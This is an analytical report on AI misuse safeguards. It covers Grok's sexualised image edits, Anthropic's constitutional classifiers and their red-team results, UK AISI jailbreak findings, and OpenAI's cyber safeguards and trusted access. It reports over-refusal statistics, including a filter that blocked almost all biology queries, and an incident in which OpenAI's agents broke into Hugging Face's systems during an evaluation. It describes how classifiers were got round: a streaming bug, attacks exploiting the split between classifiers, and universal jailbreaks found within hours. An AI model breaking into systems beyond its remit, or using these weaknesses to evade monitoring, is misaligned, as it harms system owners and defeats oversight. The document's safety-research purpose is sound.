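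On 14 January, X announced that it would no longer let anyone, paying or not, use Grok's account to create images of real people in revealing clothing such as bikinis. A week later, Conger and colleagues found that the account largely ignored requests for bikinis but still produced images of leotards and one-piece bathing suits. The restriction did not apply to Grok's app or website, where people could still generate sexual content in private.

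Reuters then tested Grok more systematically by having nine reporters give it a series of prompts. The chatbot continued to make sexualised images of people even after the reporters had warned it that the subjects did not consent, according to Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026). The Independent's *Grok generates sexualised images even when told subjects don’t consent* reported that in some cases they had told Grok the photographs showed abuse victims. However, Grok's public account no longer produced as many sexualised images as before, according to the Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images*. By early February, X had greatly reduced the public spread of the images, but people could still make them.

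xAI has given only a brief account of the cause. It described an "isolated" lapse and said it was urgently fixing "lapses in safeguards", according to Malwarebytes' *Grok continues producing sexualized images after promised fixes* (2026). X also declared that it had zero tolerance for child sexual exploitation and non-consensual nudity. "Isolated" is hard to reconcile with any of the estimates. Neither company responded when the *New York Times* asked for comment on them.

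### What the model could do and what the product allowed

The pictures prove that Grok's image model could make them, but that alone does not explain the episode, because OpenAI's image generator would also produce many sexual images without its filters. Whether xAI designed its product to prevent these images also matters, and this seems to differ between images of children and images of adults.

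xAI's policy prohibited sexualising minors, but the company failed to enforce it. Only weeks earlier, xAI had described a CSAM filter for its language models. It is unclear whether that filter also screened image edits. Even if it did, a filter that read only the written request would miss the person's age, which is visible only in the photograph.

The product probably allowed many of the edits to images of adults by design. On 14 January, X presented its ban on bikini images of real people as a new rule. The Grok 4 Fast card had also described a ban on adult content as something customers could add themselves, which implies that xAI did not impose one by default. If this reading is right, better classifiers would not have prevented most of the images, because a classifier only enforces the company's policy.

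The different results on X and in the app support the view that the product mattered more than the model. In late January, Grok refused most bikini requests on X, while people could still generate sexual images in the app. xAI may have used different models, but a restriction on the X account is the simpler explanation. If that explanation is right, xAI could have limited the number of sexual images posted publicly by adding the restriction before launch, without retraining the model.

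### The investigations

Ofcom, the UK's online safety regulator, contacted X on 5 January 2026 and opened a formal investigation a week later. According to *Ofcom investigates X over Grok deepfakes* (Mann, 2026), the regulator is examining whether X took steps to keep users from seeing illegal images, removed them quickly and used effective age checks for pornography. It is also examining whether X updated its risk assessment before making a significant change to its service, as the Online Safety Act requires. The maximum fine is £18 million or 10% of qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In the most serious cases, Ofcom can ask a court to block the site in the UK.

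The case was still open when Ofcom (2026) published an update on 14 October. Ofcom also warned X that it remained concerned about how the platform handled illegal hate and terrorist content, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026). Under the Act, Ofcom must issue a provisional decision and let the company respond before making a final one.

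The European Commission ordered X in January to preserve its documents about Grok until the end of 2026, according to The Decoder's *UK regulator investigates X over Grok AI's role in generating sexualized deepfakes*. The Commission is investigating X under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess the risks their services create. In *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, Vergnolle (2026) called the investigation a "critical stress test" of how the act works in practice, and asked whether Europe needs new rules or should enforce those it has.

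Since 2 December, the EU has banned AI systems that digitally undress people without their consent. Lawmakers adopted the ban in response to the Grok episode. Under the ban, regulators don't have to argue about whether a company assessed its risks well enough, but they still have to enforce it.

California's attorney general opened an investigation on 14 January, according to Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2026), and later sent xAI a cease-and-desist letter. Android Headlines' *Grok AI produces sexualized images in recent tests despite new restrictions* reported that attorneys general from 35 states also asked the company to explain its preventive measures.

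### xAI's later model cards

xAI's later cards are more open about mistakes. xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026), dated 12 August, has a list of changes. Five days after the first version, the company corrected several results, including those for self-harm and honesty.

xAI changed its refusal tests less. The *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026), published three months after the image episode, describes how xAI trained the model to reason about its refusal policy, using both harmful and harmless requests to teach it which requests to refuse. xAI then reused the Grok 4 card's refusal test, which consists of single written requests. A good score on that test reveals little about whether Grok would undress someone in a photograph.

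xAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* is mainly about capabilities, and the company presents it as a guide to where the model is most useful. Grok 4.5 works mainly in text and takes images only as material to interpret. Tests of such a model, however thorough, cannot show how well xAI now controls its image editor.

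## Anthropic's classifiers against help with biological and chemical weapons

xAI's model cards mention filters against help with biological and chemical weapons but give few details about them. Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, has published two papers and a long safeguards report on its own filters for the same purpose. It calls them constitutional classifiers and first used them on a released model, Claude Opus 4, in May 2025. Anthropic designed them mainly to stop universal jailbreaks because, like OpenAI, it assumes that a would-be weapon maker needs help with many steps. The difficulty is to make the classifiers strict enough to stop a determined attacker without also blocking large numbers of students, doctors and scientists.

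### How Anthropic makes the classifiers

The process starts with a constitution, a list of rules in ordinary language that divides content into allowed and disallowed categories. The chemical weapons example in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) allows explanations of high-school chemistry and lists of common medicines, and it prohibits help with acquiring or purifying restricted chemicals. The allowed categories are essential for limiting over-refusal, because a classifier trained only on dangerous chemistry might learn to block chemistry in general.

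A helpful-only model then writes questions in every category, along with harmless and harmful answers. Programs translate and paraphrase these examples and rewrite them in the style of known jailbreaks, while another model invents new attacks. Anthropic also adds harmless questions collected from contractors. This gives the company a large set of labelled examples without waiting for real people to try such questions and attacks. If it changes a rule, it can generate new examples and retrain the classifiers.

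In the 2025 design, Anthropic trained two language models on this material. The input classifier reads the user's request. The output classifier reads the answer while Claude is writing it and, after every fragment of text, estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful. If an estimate exceeds a set threshold, the product stops the answer. Checking only finished answers would be simpler, but users would have to wait for them. With streaming, users keep any text that has already appeared, so the classifier has to recognise a harmful answer early.

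The software around the classifier also has to stop an answer as soon as the classifier flags it. During testing, an implementation error let participants receive up to 128 more fragments of an answer after the output classifier had flagged it. One participant seemed to have found a universal jailbreak until Sharma and colleagues traced the result to this error.

### The 2025 tests

Anthropic first tested a prototype by inviting 405 people to attack it, and about 183 took an active part. They tried to get answers to ten prohibited questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, for up to $15,000 per report. Sharma and colleagues estimate that the participants spent 4,720 hours on the attacks (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417).

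A language model marked the answers by comparing them with a list of details that typically appeared in a helpful-only model's answers. An answer passed if it earned at least half the marks that the helpful-only model earned on average. None of the 113 reports passed on all ten questions, though nine passed on more than six. When the answers had to be as detailed as the helpful-only model's, no report passed on more than five.

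The prototype also refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, so Anthropic could not have offered it as a product. The company then built a more practical version with smaller classifiers, a longer list of allowed content and new thresholds. It tested this version with 10,000 computer-generated jailbreak attempts about chemical weapons. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), 86% succeeded against Claude alone and 4.4% with the classifiers on. The classifiers raised the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and computing costs by 23.7%.

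The prototype withstood thousands of hours of human attacks, and the later version had the low refusal rate, but neither system achieved both in these tests. The 0.38-point increase amounts to about 19 extra refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations and was not statistically significant. It also applies only to the rules on chemical weapons. When Sharma and colleagues used the improved method with the prototype's broader rules, the false-positive rate was about 1.74%.

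A separate test shows more clearly what each classifier contributed. Sharma and colleagues took a random tenth of the prompts that participants had sent to the prototype and ran them again with different safeguards. About 14% succeeded against a model that relied on refusal training, 2% when the researchers added the input classifier, and 0.5% when they added the output classifier as well. The output classifier caught about three quarters of the attacks that had got past both the model and the input classifier, so the two classifiers evidently missed different attacks, at least among these prompts.

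In February 2025, Anthropic opened a week-long public challenge with eight questions about chemical weapons. Anthropic counted 339 participants, more than 300,000 chats and about 3,700 hours of work. Nobody completed all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged that one of them had a universal jailbreak and another had a borderline one. It paid the four a total of $55,000.

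The challenge was easier than a real attack in some ways. Participants learned from an automated grader whether an answer was good enough, whereas a real attacker without expertise might have to follow the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although it would normally update them after discovering a jailbreak. But a serious attacker could spend far longer than a week and would have no reason to report a success.

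The programmer Simon Willison objected to the focus on universal jailbreaks because he thought a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions would still reveal a concerning gap. Anthropic focused on universal jailbreaks because making a weapon takes many steps. Sharma and colleagues illustrate this with a simple model in which an attacker gets a detailed answer for 60% of the steps and partial information for the rest. If only detailed answers helped, the chance of completing ten independent steps would be 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. Real attackers can try again or find a missing step elsewhere, so the calculation probably exaggerates the protection. Willison's objection is therefore a good one, and Anthropic's next paper also counted jailbreaks that worked on most of the questions.

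### Constitutional Classifiers++

In further testing, Anthropic found attacks that exploited the separation between the two classifiers, since some answers look harmless unless you read them with the request. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) replaced the pair with an exchange classifier, which reads the answer in the context of the conversation as Claude writes it. The exchange classifier made attacks harder but took 50% more computation to run than the two classifiers.

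To reduce computing costs, the researchers used a two-stage arrangement like OpenAI's, except that the first stage looks for jailbreak attempts instead of sensitive topics. A smaller classifier reads every exchange and passes about 10% of traffic to a larger one. Wrongly flagging a harmless request is acceptable at the first stage because it leads to a second check instead of a refusal.

The final version replaces the small classifier with a linear probe which, like OpenAI's activation classifiers, reads the numbers that the model computes internally. The probe multiplies each of these activations by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

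P(harmful) = σ(w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + b)

Here the a's are activations, the w's are their weights, b is a constant, and σ is a function that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Claude has already computed the activations, so the probe adds very little computation. Cunningham and colleagues give an example using Google's open Gemma models. A probe on the 27-billion-parameter version needs about 377,000 operations per fragment of text, while running even the 4-billion-parameter version as a separate classifier needs about 8 billion operations.

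Training such a probe is difficult because each label applies to a whole exchange. Suppose two answers begin with the same harmless paragraph and only one later becomes dangerous. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a 50% probability of harm throughout the shared paragraph. The researchers instead gave more weight to the places where the probe was most confident of harm, so that it could rate the opening as harmless without a penalty. They also averaged its scores over 16 fragments during training, which prevented a single odd word from triggering an alarm.

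When the probe flags an exchange as suspicious, a larger classifier also scores it, and the system combines the two scores, weighting the probe's at 55% and the classifier's at 45%. The combination did better than either alone on about 7,000 attacks. The probe's scores correlated less with the classifier's than two ordinary classifiers' scores did with each other, so the probe could catch attacks that the classifier missed. However, it also flagged harmless scientific requests more often.

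Cunningham and colleagues compared four designs. They called a jailbreak "high-risk" if it got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of the eight test questions.

| Design | Relative computing cost | High-risk jailbreaks found | Attack queries | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
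| Small classifier, then large classifier | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The clearest improvement is that the final design needs about a fortieth as much computation as the exchange classifier. Anthropic estimates that it would add about 1% to the cost of running Claude Opus 4.

In the newer paper's own comparison, the refusal rate fell by about a third, from 0.073% with the older design to 0.05% with the final one. Anthropic describes an 87% drop, from 0.38% to 0.05%, but the 0.38% comes from the small sample in the 2025 paper and measures the increase over a model without classifiers. The final design refuses slightly more traffic than the two designs before it.

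The evidence on jailbreaks is promising but limited. Testers spent about 1,736 hours on the final design and found one high-risk jailbreak, and nobody got sufficiently detailed answers to all eight questions. The rate was about 0.005 high-risk jailbreaks per thousand queries, compared with 0.019 for the older design. But with only one success, the 95% confidence interval extends to about 0.028, so the difference could be due to chance. The designs also guarded different Claude models, and Anthropic changed the questions and the payments between some of the tests.

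The number of jailbreaks found also depends on who is looking for them. The abstract of *Constitutional Classifiers++* published by ICLR, a machine-learning conference, reports that no attack in more than 560,000 queries got a model protected by the third design in the table to answer all eight questions in detail comparable to an undefended model's. Cunningham and colleagues add in a footnote to the full paper that experts outside the bounty programme did find universal jailbreaks for this design, with substantial effort and automated tools. We should expect equally determined experts to find some for the final design too.

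### False alarms when harmful requests are rare

Because almost everyone who uses Claude has a legitimate purpose, even a refusal rate of 0.38% can block many legitimate requests for every real attempt to get help with a weapon. If one request in 100,000 were such an attempt, a false-alarm rate of 0.38% would block about 380 of the other 99,999, while a rate of 0.05% would block about 50. The one-in-100,000 figure is only an illustration, since the true rate is unknown.

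Even if the classifier catches every harmful request, only one in 381 blocked requests is harmful at the higher rate, and one in 51 at the lower rate, so Anthropic could not reasonably ban people over a single blocked request.

Because harmful requests are so rare, a stricter filter can block many more legitimate requests for each additional harmful one it catches. Suppose Anthropic lowers the threshold so that the classifier catches 99% of harmful requests instead of 95%, and the false-alarm rate doubles from 0.05% to 0.10%. If 25 of 2.5 million requests are harmful, the stricter setting catches about one more of them and blocks another 1,250 legitimate requests. That may be justified to prevent help with a biological weapon, but it would be hard to justify for a minor harm. At the prototype's refusal rate of 44%, the filter would block more than a million of those requests.

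The classifier also burdens some users more than others. Someone who asks Claude to edit a letter will probably never trigger it, while a virologist may trigger it every day. Virologists send a small share of the requests, so an average over all traffic barely reflects how often the classifier affects them.

Anthropic made this trade-off deliberately with Claude Fable 5, a more capable model that it released in 2026. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked. It knew this would frustrate legitimate users, but waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months. Blocked requests went to Claude Opus 5, which is less capable in biology, so users still received an answer. A false alarm therefore does less harm, which lets the company use a stricter filter.

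In August 2026, Anthropic rewrote the constitution with more detailed exceptions for harmless uses and retrained the classifier. In its tests, the number of biology requests sent to the weaker model fell by about 85%. Better rules and training, unlike a change of threshold, can reduce false alarms without letting more harmful requests through. Anthropic says it confirmed that the new classifier still generally blocks harmful and dual-use research content, but it gives no figure for what the classifier misses. It still advises against using Fable 5 for professional biology research or drug development, because the safeguards block many questions about subjects such as virology and toxicology.

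### The ASL-3 safeguards report

Anthropic needed a wider set of safeguards when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of commitments about dangerous capabilities, requires stronger protections, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), for models that could significantly help people with basic scientific training obtain or use biological or chemical weapons. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 was capable enough to need these protections, but it could not rule this out. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the classifiers on Opus 4 at first covered only biological weapons, even though much of the earlier testing had been about chemical ones.

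Anthropic argues in its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) that its safeguards meet the policy's requirement to be "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" the model. It takes this to mean that the safeguards must significantly obstruct the most likely routes to harm, not that they must work every time. This interpretation is reasonable, since no known filter works every time, but it makes the conclusion depend heavily on Anthropic's judgement of which routes are likely, and the company keeps the details of that analysis private.

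The classifiers are supposed to make universal jailbreaks hard to find, and most of the other measures deal with those that people find anyway. Anthropic's offline monitoring runs slower, more powerful classifiers on past conversations, which can reveal jailbreaks in use. A bug bounty pays outsiders between $1,500 and $26,000 to report universal jailbreaks. Under its access controls, which are its form of trusted access, Anthropic exempts some organisations from some of the classifier restrictions and monitors how they use the exemptions. Threat intelligence firms search public forums and black markets for jailbreaks and for stolen credentials, especially from exempt organisations.

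Anthropic then uses what it learns for rapid response. A language model generates many variations on a reported jailbreak, and the company trains a new classifier on them. To test this, Anthropic divided about 16,000 prompts from the earlier human testing by date, trained a classifier on variations of the older half and tested it on the newer half. The attack success rate fell from 11% to 0.53%. Building the classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it took another one to two hours, although deployment could take days. The new classifier also had a higher false-alarm rate on a test of advanced biology, 21.5% compared with 17.9% before. Because both halves came from the same testing programme, the experiment is weaker evidence of how well the method would stop a completely new type of attack.

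In arguing that these measures are sufficient, Anthropic assumes that a non-expert attacker would need dozens of answers over weeks or months. It thinks the attacker would most likely get them by using a highly effective universal jailbreak that anyone can find through an internet search. Anthropic expects such jailbreaks to be available on no more than one day in every five to ten, because they are hard to discover and it can patch them quickly.

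Anthropic considers the other routes unlikely. An attacker who discovered a jailbreak privately, or bought one, could rely on it only until bounty hunters or other researchers found it. To misuse an exemption, someone would need to pass the vetting or steal a trusted customer's credentials. A thief would have to defeat separate security measures to steal the model's weights, whether for private use or to release to others. Anthropic also trained the classifiers to recognise attempts that use only innocent-looking questions.

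The weakest part of the argument is the estimate that an attacker would have a usable jailbreak on one day in five to ten, a forecast for which Anthropic gives no calculation. Even if it is right, an attacker who worked for 90 days would have one on 9 to 18 of them. That is a serious obstacle if the attacker needs advice every time an experiment fails, but a much smaller one if they can save their questions for a single day. Anthropic acknowledges that someone might get a detailed plan quickly and then carry it out without the model, and says it has no confident view on how likely this is.

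The bounty also has to be attractive enough for people to report what they find. In the public challenge, those who answered all eight questions averaged about 50 hours, so the maximum payment would be $520 an hour. Some people might sell their findings instead if a black-market buyer offered more, so Anthropic watches for signs of such a market.

The company also argues that a jailbroken model is less useful than an unrestricted one. It asked 24 people with scientific training but no biology experience to write a plan for acquiring an infectious virus. One group of eight had only the internet, another also had an unrestricted (helpful-only) model, and the third had a safeguarded model and a tool that applied a known jailbreak. The group with the helpful-only model did significantly better than the other two, while the jailbreak group did about as well as the group with only the internet.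 With eight people per group, the trial could easily have missed a modest benefit from the jailbreak, and Anthropic warns against assuming the result applies to other jailbreaks. Cunningham and colleagues later found that the loss of ability varies considerably. One jailbreak reduced Opus 4's score on a graduate-level science test from 74% to 32%, and another reduced it to 49%.

Another gap is that the system Anthropic released differs from the ones that people tested. The company acknowledges that its deployed classifiers might be easier to defeat, because they were smaller than those in the public challenge and had a lower target for false alarms. In automated tests, however, the release candidate blocked 98.3% of a set of attacks from the earlier bounty programme, compared with 93.1% for the prototype. Those tests did not cover new attacks, which people who want to defeat the system will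 look for.

### What the UK's testers found

Independent tests support Anthropic's claim that safeguards of this kind can make universal jailbreaks much harder to find. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, compares two unnamed leading models released six months apart. An expert using a publicly known jailbreak needed about 10 minutes to get the older model to answer requests for biological misuse. With the newer model, this took an expert more than seven hours and required developing a new jailbreak. The institute describes this as a 40-fold difference in effort. It expects a novice would need far longer to develop a similar attack, and it attributes the general progress to additional safeguards, including constitutional classifiers.

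Yet the institute found a universal jailbreak in every system it tested, and seven hours is only one working day for someone with the right skills. Once an expert has found a jailbreak, less skilled people may be able to copy it, which is why Anthropic emphasizes finding and fixing jailbreaks quickly. Researchers have since defeated classifiers in deployed products and reported their findings to the vendors before publishing them.

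The institute also reports that its universal jailbreaks extracted prohibited information with accuracy close to that of a similarly capable model without safeguards. This is consistent with Anthropic's trial, which tested one particular jailbreak. But it suggests that skilled attackers can find jailbreaks that degrade the model's answers less, so developers can't rely on that degradation as a safeguard.

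Protection is also much weaker outside the areas where developers have concentrated their efforts. On one model, the institute's experts needed five hours to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse but only 10 minutes for another type of harmful request. This is unsurprising, because classifiers trained on rules about biological weapons, like Anthropic's, are not trained to block requests for help with fraud. Extending the rules to every harmful subject would add false alarms in each, and many of those subjects have more legitimate uses than weapons research does.

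More capable models will not necessarily solve the problem either. When the institute compared models' scores on a science test with their resistance to attacks in a public competition, differences in capability explained only about 10% of the variation in resistance. How much work a developer had put into its safeguards seemed to matter much more.

When developers publish a model's weights, users can cheaply remove its refusal training and run it without any classifiers. The cost of building a model of a given ability level also falls quickly, so dangerous abilities that now exist only in well-guarded models will probably appear later in unguarded ones. The institute therefore sees strong safeguards on the leading models mainly as a way to gain time for governments and others to prepare for those abilities becoming more widely available.

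## GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra: jailbreaks found and fixed before release

Cybersecurity is difficult to filter because attackers and defenders ask for much the same help. Before fixing a software flaw, a programmer often has to show that an attacker could use it, usually by writing a small working attack called a proof-of-concept exploit. A product that refuses to write exploits therefore obstructs both groups. OpenAI faced this problem with GPT-5.5, released in late April 2026, and again with GPT-6 Astra, which was released in September and is much better at hacking. Testers found jailbreaks for both models before release, and OpenAI changed its safeguards in response. Outsiders checked only some of the changes, so it is less clear how well they worked.

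### Six hours to jailbreak GPT-5.5

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) calls the model's safeguards the company's strongest up to that point. They included refusal training, a fast classifier that recognised cybersecurity topics, a slower reasoning model that judged the answers, account reviews and a trusted access programme. OpenAI asked the UK's AI Security Institute to attack the cyber safeguards and supplied malicious requests for the test.

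The institute's experts found a universal jailbreak after six hours of work. According to OpenAI, it produced prohibited content for every request in the set, including in longer sessions where the model worked as an agent. In its 2025 comparison of two models, the UK AI Security Institute had needed seven hours or more to jailbreak the better guarded one for biological misuse. The tests differ too much for a precise comparison, but OpenAI had apparently made cyber misuse about as hard to unlock as biological misuse had been a few months earlier.

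OpenAI then made several updates to the safeguards but did not say publicly what they were. The institute, which had found the flaw, could not check whether they worked because the version OpenAI gave it had a configuration problem. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 without that check. Rerunning a known jailbreak should take much less time than finding it, so a short delay would probably have been enough. Even a successful check would have shown only that this jailbreak and close variants of it no longer worked.

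Other outside experts attacked GPT-5.5 in separate campaigns, using prompts near the boundary of OpenAI's policy on serious cyber misuse. Their attacks helped OpenAI confirm that later configurations resisted methods that had worked before. OpenAI reports that the launched configuration blocked every verified high-severity cyber jailbreak from these campaigns. It does not say whether the outside experts ran the final check themselves, and its claim does not cover the institute's jailbreak.

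For its next model, GPT-5.6, OpenAI put far more effort into finding universal jailbreaks itself. It reported in the model's system card that an automated search had used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours, or about 80 years, on a single Nvidia A100 chip. The company also introduced activation classifiers and said it would reproduce, mitigate and retest each reported jailbreak.

### Why OpenAI delayed Astra

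OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is its policy for dealing with capabilities that could cause severe harm. The company had treated its models as "High" in cybersecurity since February 2026. In early August, it held back Astra because it could not rule out that the model had reached the next level, "Critical", according to The Next Web. On 1 September, OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached the "Critical" level.

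A model reaches Critical if it can either find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems and turn them into working exploits without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal.

Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws in a browser's JavaScript engine into exploits. OpenAI thinks this score may be too high, because the model had probably learned about some of the flaws in training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given but succeeded by recalling a different one. OpenAI therefore built another test from 20 flaws that became public more recently, and Astra again did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. It also discovered two previously unknown flaws during this test.

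The most important evidence comes from laboratory tests against widely used software, in which OpenAI's experts supervised Astra but gave it no ideas. Astra broke into a browser after 29 hours. The experts then realised that the browser build lacked some of the public version's protections, so they asked Astra to adapt its attack, which took another 12 hours. In a separate test, Astra started with an ordinary user's permissions and gained full control of a well-protected operating system within 12 hours.

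Irregular, an outside company, saw no successful attack by Astra on a fully hardened target, which seems less alarming than OpenAI's own results. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges with real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but none of the seven hardest. OpenAI does not explain why its own results were different, though the targets and the time allowed may have differed. Classifying Astra as Critical was the cautious choice, and Astra's success against the official release of a major browser is a strong reason for it.

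The second cause of the delay was an incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a cyber evaluation. OpenAI says Astra was not involved, but the company paused some of its training, including part of Astra's, for two weeks while it improved the isolation and monitoring of its systems. It restarted a large training run for future versions of Astra on 28 August. Because of the incident, OpenAI prepared for harm that the model might cause on its own initiative as well as for misuse, and added a monitor for unauthorised actions by the model.

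### The safeguards against misuse

OpenAI planned its defences against misuse around three catastrophic scenarios: an exploit that spreads by itself between copies of a widely used system, an attack on industrial equipment or other critical infrastructure, and a break-in to the international financial system that costs billions of dollars. Someone trying to make a biological weapon would probably need repeated help over many steps, whereas one working exploit for a common program can do a great deal of damage. So although OpenAI gives priority to jailbreaks that work on many requests, it also tracks narrower ones that would help with an important step in an attack.

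OpenAI improved refusal training more than any other safeguard for Astra. An agent can cause harm by running commands even if it never writes a prohibited answer, so the company trains the model in simulated tasks that reward safe actions as well as safe answers. Since GPT-5.5, it has added more of these tasks and made some more realistic by basing them on real use of its products. It also trained Astra on jailbreaks.

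OpenAI can switch Astra to a stricter refusal policy for accounts it considers risky. The model then refuses most of the dual-use cyber requests it would normally accept. This is a good alternative to a ban when the evidence is ambiguous, because a wrongly suspected user can still use the model for other work. But it doesn't protect against someone who behaves well until their first harmful request.

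OpenAI uses the same protections outside the model for cybersecurity as for biology. Activation classifiers can pause an answer while Astra is writing it. Fast topic classifiers pass relevant conversations to a slower reasoning monitor, which blocks high-risk answers. For the general public, the monitor also blocks some security work that is often legitimate, including using agents to search for flaws on a large scale and linking several exploits into one attack.

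OpenAI says the reasoning monitor performs about as well as it did for GPT-5.5. If so, the improvements since April came mainly from other safeguards. OpenAI says GPT-5.6 improved the protections around the model, while Astra improved the model's own refusals and added monitoring that covers more than one conversation.

OpenAI uses the wider monitoring for higher-risk users, to catch attacks split into innocent-looking steps. When it reviews accounts, it looks for patterns such as repeated attempts to link exploits. With GPT-5.5, OpenAI also made arrangements with business customers whose products involve a lot of security work. Some of these customers keep content that OpenAI's classifiers flag as a severe risk so that OpenAI can investigate it, and others share intelligence about threats.

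These checks will sometimes interrupt people who are doing nothing wrong, because much of cybersecurity looks like ordinary programming. OpenAI warns that the safeguards may slow or stop long-running agent tasks and work with no obvious connection to security. It expected more of this disruption at launch than it ultimately wants.

### What defenders get through trusted access

Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that security professionals had already been struggling with frequent refusals from the leading models. OpenAI responded by loosening the restrictions for people it has vetted. It expanded its Trusted Access for Cyber programme with GPT-5.5, and two weeks after that model's release, *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.5-Cyber* (2026) announced a limited preview of a model specifically for security work.

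In August, OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) introduced two levels of access. Axios reported that Daybreak Blue gave approved defenders GPT-5.6 Sol without the cyber restrictions OpenAI places around the model. Daybreak Red gave access to a separate model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, for more advanced research.

Tests of Astra show how much difference the access level makes. With standard access, it completed 2.4% of tasks that asked for a proof-of-concept exploit, and with Daybreak Blue, it completed 92%. The table also gives OpenAI's results for red-teaming, which here means authorised attacks on an organisation's own systems. Its last column shows how much of the work that Daybreak Blue makes possible is unavailable with standard access:

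share withheld = 1 − (standard completion ÷ Daybreak Blue completion)

| Task | Model | Standard access | Daybreak Blue | Share withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proof-of-concept exploits | GPT-5.6 Sol | 5% | 90% | 94% |
| Proof-of-concept exploits | Astra | 2.4% | 92% | 97% |
| Cyber red-teaming | GPT-5.6 Sol | 8% | 66% | 88% |
| Cyber red-teaming | Astra | 7.4% | 76.9% | 90% |

The 2.4% means that someone with an ordinary account will rarely get an exploit by asking for one, whether they are an attacker or a defender who wants to test a repair. No threshold would block attackers without also blocking defenders, since their requests may be identical. Trusted access deals with this by treating users differently, so OpenAI has to judge people and organisations as well as requests.

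Daybreak Blue removes restrictions around GPT-5.6 Sol and leaves the model unchanged, so the rise from 5% to 90% must come mostly from removing those restrictions. If Daybreak Blue works the same way for Astra, then Astra would usually write these exploits if the product's filters didn't stop it. In that case, an attacker could get one by getting past the filters or using a trusted account, without jailbreaking the model.

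Stolen accounts are a serious concern, so OpenAI requires individual members to turn on extra account security and gives only standard access to those who don't. The Next Web also lists identity checks, monitoring, limits on approved uses and legal attestations among the conditions. These measures make misuse riskier for the person attempting it, but an employee of an approved company could still abuse the access.

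In a separate test of more advanced cyber requests, Astra fully completed only 3.5% even with Daybreak Blue switched on. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.6-Cyber for Advanced Defensive Security Testing* gives results from what appears to be the same test: 2% for GPT-5.6 Sol with Daybreak Blue, 57.3% for GPT-5.5-Cyber and 95% for GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI had trained to refuse less often.

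In August, OpenAI was offering vetted users a model that completed nearly all of these requests while holding back Astra. This was consistent with its policy, because it rated GPT-5.6-Cyber as High and could not rule out Critical for Astra. The Next Web pointed out that the Preparedness Framework restricts models according to what they can do and does not decide who may use them. Keeping the most permissive behaviour out of the most capable model is sensible because it limits the damage someone could do with a stolen account. OpenAI has since added a GPT-6 Cyber system card to its list of safety documents, so it has continued to develop separate models for this work.

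OpenAI released Astra broadly in September but at first let only a small group of testers use it for advanced security work. It planned to expand access through Daybreak Blue later. This limited the risk of misuse but left most defenders with older models for their hardest work.

A council of outside security advisers that OpenAI consulted about GPT-5.5 recommended keeping many kinds of research on flaws generally available, provided that users work on their own systems, open-source software or a lab set-up, and receive only defensive material, such as crash reports or tests of a fix. The advisers thought some advanced work was too sensitive for general access but still important for verified defenders. Their first recommendation is difficult to apply because a product usually cannot determine who owns the system a user is working on.

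### Jailbreak tests of the bare model

OpenAI's jailbreak tests of the bare model, in which Astra refused 97.3% of attacks on high-risk biology and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 5.8%, also covered violence and cyber attacks. OpenAI later added GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, two cheaper models from the same family as Astra. The table shows the share of attacks that each model refused:

| Type of attack | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Astra | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6 Luna |
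|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, high-risk | 11.5% | 5.8% | 97.3% | 85.8% | 73.8% |
| Biology, severe | 12.1% | 10.3% | 98.2% | 81.3% | 73.0% |
| Violence, moderate | 22.3% | 21.6% | 94.7% | 89.5% | 77.0% |
| Violence, severe | 38.0% | 48.3% | 98.3% | 90.5% | 89.3% |
| Cyber | 57.0% | 59.0% | 91.5% | 79.8% | 87.5% |

The comparison is biased in Astra's favour because the attack programs targeted earlier GPT models. Such a bias can be large. Suppose two models each fail on 10% of all attacks, and their failures are independent. If a tester collects only attacks that defeat the first model, that model will refuse none of them and the second will refuse about 90%, even though the two are equally robust. OpenAI's selection was less extreme, since the older models refused some of the prompts, but it biases the comparison in the same direction.

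The confidence intervals do not account for this bias. For high-risk biology, they run from 3.6% to 8.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and from 95.6% to 98.7% for Astra, so the difference is not due to chance. But the intervals cover only the uncertainty from using a limited number of prompts. A larger set of prompts with the same bias would narrow them and leave the comparison just as misleading.

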